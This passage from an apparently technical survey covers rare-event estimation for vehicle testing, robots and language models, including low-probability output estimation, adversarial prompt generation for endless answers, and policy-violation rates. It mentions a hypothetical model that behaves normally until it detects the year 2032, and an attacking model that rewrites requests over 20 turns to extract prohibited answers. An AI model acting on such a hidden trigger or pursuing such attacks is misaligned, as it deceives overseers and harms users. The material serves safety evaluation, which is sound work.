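The simulator can also produce the wrong outcome, for example by giving a car better brakes than it has. This moves the failure boundary, as an error in an engineer's substitute model does. *Sim2Val* (2025) corrects for such errors by simulating the same situations that a vehicle recorded on the road. It measures how the simulated and real results differ in these pairs, then uses the difference to correct the average of a larger set of simulations. In one test, which measured the closest distance to another object, 138 real intersection events combined with 781 simulated ones gave the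 same precision as 807 real events. The simulated and real distances were almost perfectly correlated. If the real recordings contain no crashes, they provide little information about whether the simulator simulates crashes accurately.

### Recent work on vehicles and robots

Much current research on vehicle testing looks for dangerous scenarios without estimating their probability. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large car company which testing problems mattered most. One of the two top answers was how to argue that testing is complete for a system that uses a single network from camera to steering. They found only one suitable paper on that question and 16 on testing approaches. All 16 mainly generated critical scenarios, and one of them used subset simulation with real car-following data.

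Failures are also scarce in robotics. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a control policy for the Go2 robot fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs, so collecting 100 failures by direct sampling would take about 280,000 runs. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure. The paper instead samples critical situations more often and reserves a small share ε of the proposal distribution to keep every situation possible. If that share follows the reference distribution, no starting situation can have a weight above 1/ε. Over many steps the weights multiply, which weakens this protection.

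A limit on the weights also makes a formal guarantee possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the measured variance and the largest value a sample could take. At 95% confidence, one standard form of the inequality adds about 8.6b/N to the error bound, where N is the number of runs and b is the largest weight a failure could have. If b is 1, reducing that term to one in a million takes 8.6 million runs. It takes only 8,600 if the tester can show that every failure has a weight below 0.001.

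## Language models: rare failures across prompts

As with traffic, nobody has an exact model of what users type, so researchers who vary a language model's prompt have mostly tried rare-event methods on artificial prompt distributions. The simplest of these draw each token independently. Researchers can run a model on billions of such prompts, enough for some very rare outputs to appear a few times, and compare an estimate with the actual count.

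*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tests several methods for estimating how often a small language model gives a particular token the highest logit on a random input. The models have one, two or four layers and use greedy decoding, so only the input is random. To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions. They tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

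The tokens are harmless and stand in for harmful outputs. Wu and Hilton wanted an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model on them. A developer who could estimate the total probability of such inputs could train the model to reduce that probability, even without an example.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the output

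Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes two methods that are forms of importance sampling. One of them, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients to predict how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's logit. It then multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales the probabilities at each position to sum to 1. Here s is the predicted effect, and T controls how strongly the proposal distribution favours tokens with larger predicted effects. Suppose that T is 1 and that, at one position, a token has a probability of 0.001 and a predicted effect of 4, while every other token has an effect of 0. The token's probability rises to about 0.052, and every input that contains it at that position has its weight multiplied by 0.001/0.052, or about 0.019.

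ITGIS treats each position separately, so it cannot favour tokens that work only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can. Its proposal distribution gives an input x a probability proportional to r(x)e^(s(x)/T), where r is the reference distribution and s(x) is now the target token's actual logit. A Markov chain draws inputs from this distribution. The constant of proportionality is unknown, but it cancels when the tester divides one weighted sum by another:

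estimate of p = Σ I(x_k) e^(−s(x_k)/T) ÷ Σ e^(−s(x_k)/T),

where I(x_k) is 1 if the input x_k makes the model pick the target token and 0 otherwise.

Each search gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that triggers the token, which often happens for the rarest tokens.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Wu and Hilton's other methods don't need an input that triggers the failure. The simplest, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit on random inputs and fits a normal distribution to the differences. If the differences average −12 with a standard deviation of 3, the target token has the highest logit only when the difference reaches zero, four standard deviations above the average. The probability of this under a normal distribution is 0.0000317. The estimate is right only if the differences still follow the normal distribution far beyond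 the recorded data.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes more use of the data by recombining parts of the model's activations. It records the activations just before the model converts them to logits, then whitens them, rotating and rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs used to compute each reference value, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

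The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose that every input with a strong push towards the target token has an even stronger push towards a rival token. The model never picks the target, but QLD can pair the strong push from one input with the remainder of another that has no strong rival, and so estimate a positive probability that the model picks the target.

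Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat extrapolation, and that both beat direct Monte Carlo. Hilton (2025) nevertheless argued in *Low probability estimation* that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than black-box methods. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Present-day prompts would not trigger the change, and a search over prompts might find none that come close enough to guide it, but the network would already contain the mechanism that checks the date.

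### Multilevel splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu took up this idea in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), applies multilevel splitting to the same activations that QLD uses. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. The algorithm estimates the probability of one target token as follows.

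1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations and whiten them. Each activation is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Choose a formula for the distribution of these activations, which the Markov chains will use as their reference distribution.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations. Score each by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so that the target wins when the score reaches zero.
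4. Set the next level at the 60th percentile of the scores. Keep the 40% of activations above it and copy them at random to restore the population to 2,000.
5. Move every copy by 900 Langevin steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions that passed each level.

The score is the same kind of margin that testers use for image classifiers. The formula in step 2 is new, and is needed because a Metropolis rule compares the probability densities of two activations. Parulekar and Liu treat the whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, while this Student-t variable does so about twice in a thousand.

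Each Langevin step moves an activation u to

u′ = u + h∇ln π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h sets the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. The gradient belongs to the fitted density, so it pulls activations back towards typical values and not towards failure. Only the rising levels move the population towards failure. For a coordinate with value u, the pull is −6u/(5 + u²), which is −1 at u = 1 and only about −0.6 at u = 10. Under a normal distribution the pull at 10 would be −10, so the heavier tail lets a few coordinates stay extreme.

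Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels and 40 million score evaluations. Each evaluation runs only the last step of the model, but GA-AMLS still takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token, and three to seven times as long as the two input searches.

### Lower bias, wider scatter

Parulekar and Liu compared the four methods with a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally. Lower values are better:

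| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

The near tie on the two-layer model comes from a single input distribution, hex, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had a loss of 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged about 19 and QLD about 52.

The input searches do worst here, although Wu and Hilton had ranked them first. One reason is that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference values before scoring them. This corrects estimates of zero, but testers can do it only if they know the reference values. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, and also fixed a coding error that had made QLD's estimates less accurate.

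QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates were centred closer to the reference values but varied more from token to token. QLD therefore did better under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily. It also did better on the two- and four-layer models for tokens with probabilities above about one in two million, so GA-AMLS is mainly better for the rarest tokens.

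Parulekar and Liu then ran both methods five times on each of 264 tokens, including 24 they had picked because GA-AMLS badly underestimated them. The five GA-AMLS estimates for a token typically differed by no more than about 25%, but the errors varied much more across tokens, with a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude (factors of about 5 and 1,300). As with the cross-entropy method, close agreement between runs did not mean the estimates were accurate.

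The chains seem to work well. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, the scores became nearly independent of their earlier values after about 10 steps, and each level has 900 steps. The fitted distribution is a more likely cause of the large errors. After the first level, the chains use this distribution instead of the recorded activations, so the algorithm estimates the probability of failure under the fitted distribution.

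On 12 tokens from the hex distribution, Parulekar and Liu changed the formula and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Formula for each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

The choice hardly mattered on two other input distributions. The count covers only severe underestimates, so it does not show that three degrees of freedom gives the most accurate estimates, since a tail that is too heavy could make failures look too common. Letting all 512 coordinates become extreme together, instead of independently, removed the one bad estimate at five degrees of freedom, but this is weak evidence because it involves only one token.

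Even with a better formula, an extreme activation may not correspond to any input. The tests also cover only one output token at a time, in models with at most four layers. Nobody has shown that such a simple formula would describe the activations of a modern language model.

### Turning random numbers into prompts

RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, needs only a model's replies to prompts, not its activations, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. It runs ordinary subset simulation on lists of random numbers and converts each list into a prompt.

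The conversion uses a surrogate, a language model whose token embeddings are public. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Each test case goes through these steps.

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z by a fixed random rotation and map the result into the surrogate's embedding space.
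3. At each position, pick the token whose embedding is closest to the mapped point.
4. Join the 40 tokens into a text and send it to the model under test.
5. Score the reply.

For position ℓ, the mapped point is

e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, R_ℓ is the rotation and Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space. Eshra and colleagues draw Q and the rotations once and keep them fixed, so every z always gives the same prompt.

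This makes subset simulation possible, because the reference density of z is a simple formula and the algorithm can change z by any small amount, even though the text changes only when a point moves closer to a different token. Eshra and colleagues use 1,000 cases per level, a level probability of 0.1, and the component-wise Metropolis steps that Au and Beck developed for earthquake engineering.

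The procedure doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, so the prompts are mostly gibberish. Tokens near the centre of the embedding space also appear more often than others, because the mapped points lie close to the centre. If embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, compressing them to 200 numbers leaves these points with only about 5% of the variance of real token embeddings.

### Answers that never end

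Eshra and colleagues looked for two failures that waste computing time. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, which they score as

1 − D₂D₃D₄,

where D_n is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. Failure begins at a score of 0.99. An answer in which only a fifth of the two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct scores 0.992.

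They ran 42 combinations of model, surrogate and failure. Each run began with 200 random prompts and stopped there if at least 20 of them caused a failure. This happened in 16 cases, so in those the method was just direct Monte Carlo. Their failure probabilities ranged from 0.16 to 1. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, failed on all 200 prompts.

The others went through one to three intermediate levels and took 1,900, 2,800 or 3,700 queries. Only six of the 24 subset simulation estimates for open-weight models were below 0.006, the level below which Beck and Zuev's formula favours subset simulation over direct sampling. The lowest was 0.00041, for repetition by Qwen3-14B.

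Once an answer fails to stop, it usually continues until it hits the limit. In one run on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the intermediate levels were 637 and 1,267 tokens and the final estimate was 0.0093. The two levels contribute a factor of 0.01, so about 93% of the answers in the last population reached 20,000 tokens. When Eshra and colleagues raised the threshold for this model to 100,000 tokens, the estimate was 0.015, no lower than before.

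To check accuracy, Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times on each of four combinations and compared the average estimates with direct Monte Carlo. All four averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals from direct sampling. The researchers limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities this check covered. The check provides little evidence about accuracy for failures that occur once in a million prompts, a probability that no run in the main experiments came near.

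### Two commercial models

Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models from early 2026 on answer length, using Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

| Model and reasoning effort | Failure threshold | Queries | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 0.0131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 0.000335 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 0.000233 |

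For GPT-5.4, direct Monte Carlo with 1,900 queries would have found about 25 failures and been at least as precise as subset simulation. The high-effort run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a better case for subset simulation, because direct Monte Carlo with 3,700 queries would have found about one failure. By Beck and Zuev's formula, a subset simulation run of this size has a relative error of about 34%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 25,000 queries to match that.

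GPT-5.4's estimated failure probability is 39 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, but the two models used different reasoning settings. A safety filter also blocked 73% of the random prompts before Claude could answer them. If blocked prompts never count as long answers, and the filter blocked the same share in the high-effort run, Claude's failure probability on the prompts that got through was about 0.0012. In nearly all of its failures, GPT-5.4 used its whole token budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

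Unlike the open-weight models, both commercial models sampled their tokens at random, so the same prompt could get a short answer once and an endless one the next time. Subset simulation can handle this if it keeps the recorded answer to each prompt instead of generating another. Each case is then a prompt paired with one random answer, and each new candidate includes a newly generated answer. The resulting probability therefore reflects the choice of tokens as well as the choice of prompt. The chains may also become less efficient, because a long answer that occurred by chance is a poor predictor of the answers to similar prompts.

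### How much the surrogate matters

For most of the open-weight models, Eshra and colleagues built prompts first from the model's own embeddings and then from those of Qwen3-0.6B. For answers of at least 20,000 tokens, five of the models gave these estimates:

| Model | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
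| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Nemotron-Nano has the highest failure probability of the five models in the first column and the second lowest in the other. This drop, by a factor of 59, is the largest in the study. Qwen3-14B's failure probability barely changes, perhaps because the model shares its vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B.

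With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimates for the ten open-weight models range from 0.0013 to 1 on the same prompts, though their order could change with a different surrogate.

Other settings also affect the estimate. For Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompt from 20 to 80 tokens reduced the estimate from 0.010 to 0.00086. Using 100 random numbers instead of 200 reduced it from 0.0039 to 0.00077. In one run with 100 random numbers and the model's own embeddings, two successive levels had the same threshold because of tied scores, and the study reports no estimate for that run.

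### Learning the score from labelled failures

Wang and colleagues learn a score from examples when harmful behaviour has no natural scale. Their method, SCARCE, starts with cases that people or another model have labelled as failures or as normal. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, and a formula they call a ruler scores a new case by how close it is to the failures.

One ruler measures how far a case lies along the line from the average normal case to the average failure:

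G(z) = (z − o) · (μ_b − μ_g)/‖μ_b − μ_g‖,

where z is the case, μ_b and μ_g are the averages of the failures and the normal cases, and o is a fixed starting point. Another measures the distance to the centre of the failures, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction. Subset simulation then uses the ruler as its severity score.

Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. A failure was a small change to the image that altered the classifier's answer. Testing a million random changes per image gave an average failure probability of 0.00403. Five versions of SCARCE gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, with a mean absolute error of about 0.00001 per image. Ordinary subset simulation, with settings from an earlier study, gave 0.0096, more than twice the correct value.

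The test shows that a learned score can work, but not that it saves computation. SCARCE used between 661,000 and 715,000 queries per image. At the average failure probability, direct Monte Carlo needs only about 25,000 queries for a 10% error, and 667,000 queries would reduce the error to about 2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for ordinary subset simulation to badly chosen settings, so it is not evidence against hand-made scores in general.

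### Policy violations

Wang and colleagues estimated how often a conversation with a language model leads to an answer that breaks a safety policy. An attacking model repeatedly rewrote requests over 20 turns to get prohibited answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reply counted as a violation if a judging model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave it more than an 80% chance of being unsafe. SCARCE used the judging model's activations as its list of numbers.

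These attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases at a given turn, which is far too common to need subset simulation. To make violations rare, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a fraction η of users are attackers and that everyone else causes no violations. The target probability is then η times the attack success rate, or 0.0001 when η = 0.001 and the success rate is 10%. The rarity comes entirely from the choice of η, so the experiment does not test whether SCARCE can find violations that are rare among attacks.

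The most accurate estimates came from scoring activations along the direction in which they varied most. These estimates differed from the target by 2.6% on average, for values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. The distance-based score, one of the best on MNIST, had an average error of 57%. The language-model data barely varied in 56 of the 64 dimensions, and adjusting for spread magnified the noise in them. Raising the population from 20,000 to 500,000 did not help, because the error came from the score, not random sampling.

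The average error was 2.6%, much smaller than the uncertainty in the targets, which was about 28%. This can happen because the labelled conversations appear to supply both the targets and a correction that SCARCE applies to its estimates, so chance errors in the labelled data would shift the targets and the estimates in the same way.

### Correcting for an imperfect score

No ruler separates failures from normal cases perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore let subset simulation estimate the probability of an easier event, that the score exceeds a threshold τ, and then correct the result:

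P(failure) = P(score above τ) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of cases above τ that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score above τ. If the score exceeds τ once in 10,000 cases, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, the failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.00008.

The equation is always true, but precision and recall have to be those of the distribution under test. Write out both shares for a set of labelled cases, and the number of failures above τ cancels:

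precision/recall = (number of failures) ÷ (number of cases above τ).

If the labelled cases come from the distribution under test, multiplying this ratio by the share of cases above τ just gives the share of failures among the labelled cases. The tester could have counted those failures directly, and subset simulation was supposed to make such counting unnecessary.

In practice, the labelled cases come from a set with a higher failure rate than in use, and the tester has to assume that the correction also holds in use. Suppose that 75% of failures and one normal case in 1,000 score above τ. In a labelled set where a tenth of the cases are failures, precision is 99%. In use, where one case in 10,000 is a failure, precision is 7%. With the correction from the labelled set, the estimated failure rate would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.0001, or 14 times too high.

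Wang and colleagues recognize this problem. They calculate that if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the estimate doubles when normal queries cross the threshold at a thousandth of the rate of attackers' queries. They therefore suggest choosing rulers by how rarely normal cases score like failures. Across six families of rulers, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, but the sample is small and the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 1.

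Another experiment tested whether a correction carries over to a different style of attack. At η = 0.001, the best ruler and its threshold still worked, but the old correction gave an estimate 42% too low. Recalculating precision and recall from labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to 3%. At η = 0.0001, the recalculated correction gave an estimate 45% too high with 20,000 cases per level and 7% too high with 200,000. The correction therefore needs new labelled violations for a new kind of attack, but a developer has none for an attack that nobody has seen, and such an attack might not even get a high score.

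### A bound on overestimates only

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if the tester looks at the results after every level and decides when to stop. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance is at least 1 − δ that

estimate ≤ (true probability)/δ

at every level of the run. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the estimate is at most 20 times too high.

The proof tracks the ratio of the estimate to the true probability from level to level. The ratio starts at 1, is never negative and, under the proof's assumption, does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ.

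The bound gives a lower limit on the true failure probability. An estimate of one in a million means, at 95% confidence, that failures occur at least once in 20 million cases. The bound does not limit underestimates, which are usually more dangerous, so an algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy it. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs an upper limit. The appendix to the SCARCE paper describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but the inequality does not support that. In the corrected version, the bound also assumes that precision and recall are exact, so it does not cover errors in the correction.

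The assumption is that each level's estimated probability is, on average, no higher than the true one, given everything that happened earlier in the run. At intermediate levels the algorithm always records a fixed estimate, usually 0.1, so the assumption holds only if the true chance of passing each of these levels is at least 0.1 in every run. But the algorithm sets each level from a random sample, and in the normal-tail example the true chance of passing the first level falls below 0.1 in about half of all runs. With several levels, most runs will break the assumption at one or more of them.

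Small violations of this assumption have little effect. If the recorded probability were at most 10% too high at each of four levels, the factor of 20 would grow to about 29. Chains that stay in one part of the failure region could cause much larger violations. Wang and colleagues consider the assumption satisfied in their experiments because their estimates came close to the reference values. This check is possible only when failures are common enough to count.

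## Language models: rare failures among answers to one prompt

Sometimes the tester already knows which prompt matters. For example, a company may give an agent the same instructions thousands of times a day, or a developer may want to know how often a model complies with a particular dangerous request. The prompt then stays fixed, unlike in Eshra and colleagues' RARETRAP, and p is the probability that a randomly sampled answer is a failure.

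When the prompt is fixed, the reference distribution is the model's own distribution over answers, and the tester can split unfinished answers without any Metropolis steps. The hard part is judging from the first few words whether an answer is likely to end in failure.

### Copying promising answers

Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text. The original model writes every token, and the tester only decides which unfinished answers get more continuations.

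1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer to the next checkpoint, such as a certain number of tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Divide the N places among the groups, usually equally. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members with replacement, choosing each member with a probability proportional to its weight.
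5. Divide the group's total weight equally among the answers drawn.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last stretch of text, let the model finish every answer, and add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose there are four answers, A to D, each with a weight of 0.25. At the first checkpoint, A has begun to comply with a dangerous request and the others have begun to refuse. The tester puts A in one group and the refusals in another, with two places for each group. A fills both places in its group, so each copy gets a weight of 0.125. The three refusals have a total weight of 0.75. The tester draws two of them, say B and D, and gives each a weight of 0.375.

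By the second checkpoint, one copy of A has switched to refusing. The complying group now has a weight of 0.125 and the refusing group 0.875. The remaining complying answer is copied to fill two places, each with a weight of 0.0625, and two of the three refusals are kept with a weight of 0.4375 each. If one of the complying copies ends in failure and the other three answers are harmless, the estimate is 0.0625. Four independent answers could only have given an estimate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

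### Why no grouping can bias the estimate

The ideal score h(x) of an unfinished answer x is the chance that it ends in failure. The tester doesn't know h, but the total Σ w_i h(x_i), where w_i is the weight of answer i, is useful for analyzing the estimate. At the start every answer is empty, so the total is p. At the end h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the total is the estimate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if no step changes the total on average.

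Writing more text doesn't change it, because h is the average of its own values one token later. Resampling doesn't either. Suppose a group has a total weight W and n places. Each place goes to answer i with probability w_i/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the group's total after resampling is on average

n × (W/n) × Σ (w_i/W) h(x_i) = Σ w_i h(x_i),

which is what it was before. The result doesn't depend on how the tester formed the group, or on n as long as it is at least 1.

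In the example, suppose that the chance of ending in failure is 0.04 for A, 0 for B, 0.001 for C and 0.002 for D. The total is 0.25 × 0.043 = 0.01075. With A in a group of its own, the average total after resampling is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.01075. If a tester carelessly groups A with B and C with D, the average is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0015, which is also 0.01075, so neither grouping biases the estimate. The careless grouping makes it less precise, though, because one time in four B takes both of the first group's places and A, the only promising answer, is lost.

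### How much a good signal helps

Liu and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate for a large N. Apart from a term for the first stretch of text, each checkpoint adds

Σ_b (π_b²/α_b) × (U_b + V_b)

to N times the variance. Here π_b is the chance that an ordinary answer falls into group b, and α_b is the share of places that the group gets. V_b measures how much the chance of failure varies within the group, and U_b how much the next stretch of text will change it.

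Suppose four groups each get a quarter of the places, and one of them contains only a thousandth of ordinary answers. Its factor π²/α is 0.000004. Without resampling, it would get a thousandth of the places and have a factor of 0.001, so resampling reduces its contribution 250-fold. A group that contains nearly all ordinary answers also gets only a quarter of the places, so its factor rises from about 1 to about 4. The method does better than direct Monte Carlo if most future failures are in the rare group, but it can do worse if many of them are still in the common one.

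Early in an answer, the severity score is a weak signal of how the answer will end, because a few harmless words could lead to many different endings. Liu and colleagues therefore group answers with similar model activations at the first checkpoints, then switch to grouping by severity score from a later checkpoint.

They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and used a classifier to score how toxic each story was. For one prompt about a girl and an old cabinet, direct Monte Carlo with 1,048,576 stories gave a failure probability of 0.0000124. They then ran each version of the method about 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The gain is the number of samples direct Monte Carlo would need for the same precision, divided by the number used:

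| Signal for grouping | Mean estimate | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, averaged over all tokens, then severity score | 0.0000129 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and the final layer, latest token, then severity score | 0.0000125 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then severity score | 0.0000119 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Severity score only | 0.0000186 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 0.0000214 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

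With the severity score alone, 97% of the final stories were failures, but the estimate was less precise than the one from direct sampling. Many of those failures probably descended from the same few early sentences, so they provided little independent information. A high share of failures in the final population is therefore a poor sign of accuracy.

Even the best version has a relative error of about 160% in a single run, compared with 237% for direct Monte Carlo. Reducing its error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples. The mean estimates can't show which version is most accurate, because the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%. A tester with a new prompt also doesn't know in advance which layer will work, although Liu and colleagues found the average over all tokens in the final layer comparatively reliable across their prompts.

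### Guiding the choice of words

In weighted ensemble sampling, the model still samples each word with its usual probabilities. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also makes promising words more likely. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function ψ, called a twist, to predict how valuable an unfinished answer will turn out to be. The best possible twist for estimating a failure probability is the ideal score.

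The sampler chooses the next token u with probability proportional to p(u) × ψ(u), where p(u) is the model's own probability for the token and ψ(u) is the twist after adding it. Suppose the model begins 1 in 1,000 answers with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", and the twists are 0.5 after "Sure" and 0.0001 after "Sorry". The products are 0.0005 and about 0.0001, so the sampler chooses "Sure" about 83% of the time.

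A weight corrects for this. Each new token multiplies the answer's weight by

[p(u)/q(u)] × [ψ(after u)/ψ(before u)],

where q(u) is the probability with which the sampler chose the token. The tester resamples the population according to these weights, as in other forms of sequential Monte Carlo. Setting ψ to 1 before the first token and to the pass/fail label after the last, and multiplying the average weights from every step, gives the estimate of p. Inaccurate twists increase its variance but don't bias it, provided that they never rule out an answer that could fail.

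Zhao and colleagues train the twists by contrasting text from the distribution they want to sample with text from the current sampler. Yang and colleagues point out that, for a yes-or-no failure, this requires examples of failures, which are scarce. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar difficulty in text generation by repeatedly retraining the model on its own guided output, which makes the desired text less rare.

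Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng take an approach closer to subset simulation in *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*, posted in August 2026. Their sampler first trains twists on examples of a mild failure, which are easy to find. These twists make the next, more severe level common enough to provide new examples, and the process repeats with progressively rarer failures. The method requires a graded severity score, and it could still miss a kind of failure that has no milder form.

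Zhao and colleagues also provide an upper bound on the logarithm of the quantity they estimate, which here is p. The logarithm of an ordinary estimate is too low on average, so on average the two values bracket log p. But the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target distribution, meaning a failure that the original model produced by ordinary sampling, so the bound can't be used for the rarest failures.

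### Regrowing an answer from a random point

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with complete answers. They use a tilted distribution, which gives an answer x a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(bφ(x)),

where p(x) is its probability under the original model, φ(x) is its severity score and b is the strength of the tilt. With b = 0 this is the original distribution, and a larger b makes severe answers more common.

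A Markov chain draws answers from the tilted distribution. At each step, the algorithm picks a random point in the current answer, deletes everything after it and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts the new answer with probability

min(1, e^(b(φ_new − φ_old))).

With b = 0.5, a new answer that lowers severity from 6 to 4 is accepted with probability 0.37, while one that raises severity is always accepted. The rule doesn't include the probabilities of the old and new endings because the model wrote the new ending, so they cancel. If answers can differ in length, the exponential must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new length. The earlier the cut, the more of the answer the model rewrites.

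A single strong tilt produces many severe answers but few ordinary ones, so Dorman and colleagues combine samples from several tilts. If a_k is the share of the N samples drawn with tilt b_k, then

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ_i I(x_i) ÷ [Σ_k a_k e^(b_k φ(x_i))/Z_k],

where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each Z_k is the average of e^(b_k φ) under the original model. Putting e^(b_k φ) in place of I in the same formula gives an equation for each Z_k, and a computer solves them together.

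In the normal-tail example, a tilt of 4 moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to 4, and Z is e^8, or about 2,981. If half the samples come from the original distribution and half from this tilt, a failure at x = 4 has a weight of 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2,981), or about 0.00067. But the two halves barely overlap, so the samples would give a poor estimate of Z if it were unknown. Intermediate tilts provide overlap, much like the levels in subset simulation.

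Dorman and colleagues used the even smaller TinyStories-8M to continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. Their main severity score was the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the school level needed to understand a text. A high score is a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour, since the model is supposed to write for small children. They ran the chains with ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction, dropped the first tenth of each chain, and discarded all samples from any tilt where parallel chains disagreed too much.

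With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the tilted samples reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those direct sampling could detect, and gave much narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. Among the failures, many of the hardest texts to read repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens could give an early warning with little computation.

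No direct count confirms the lowest densities. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by almost 100%, so they consider these estimates probably right to within an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes smoothly. If nearly every answer scores zero, the rule accepts almost every new ending, and the chain moves as it would without the tilt.

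### Sampling from an altered model

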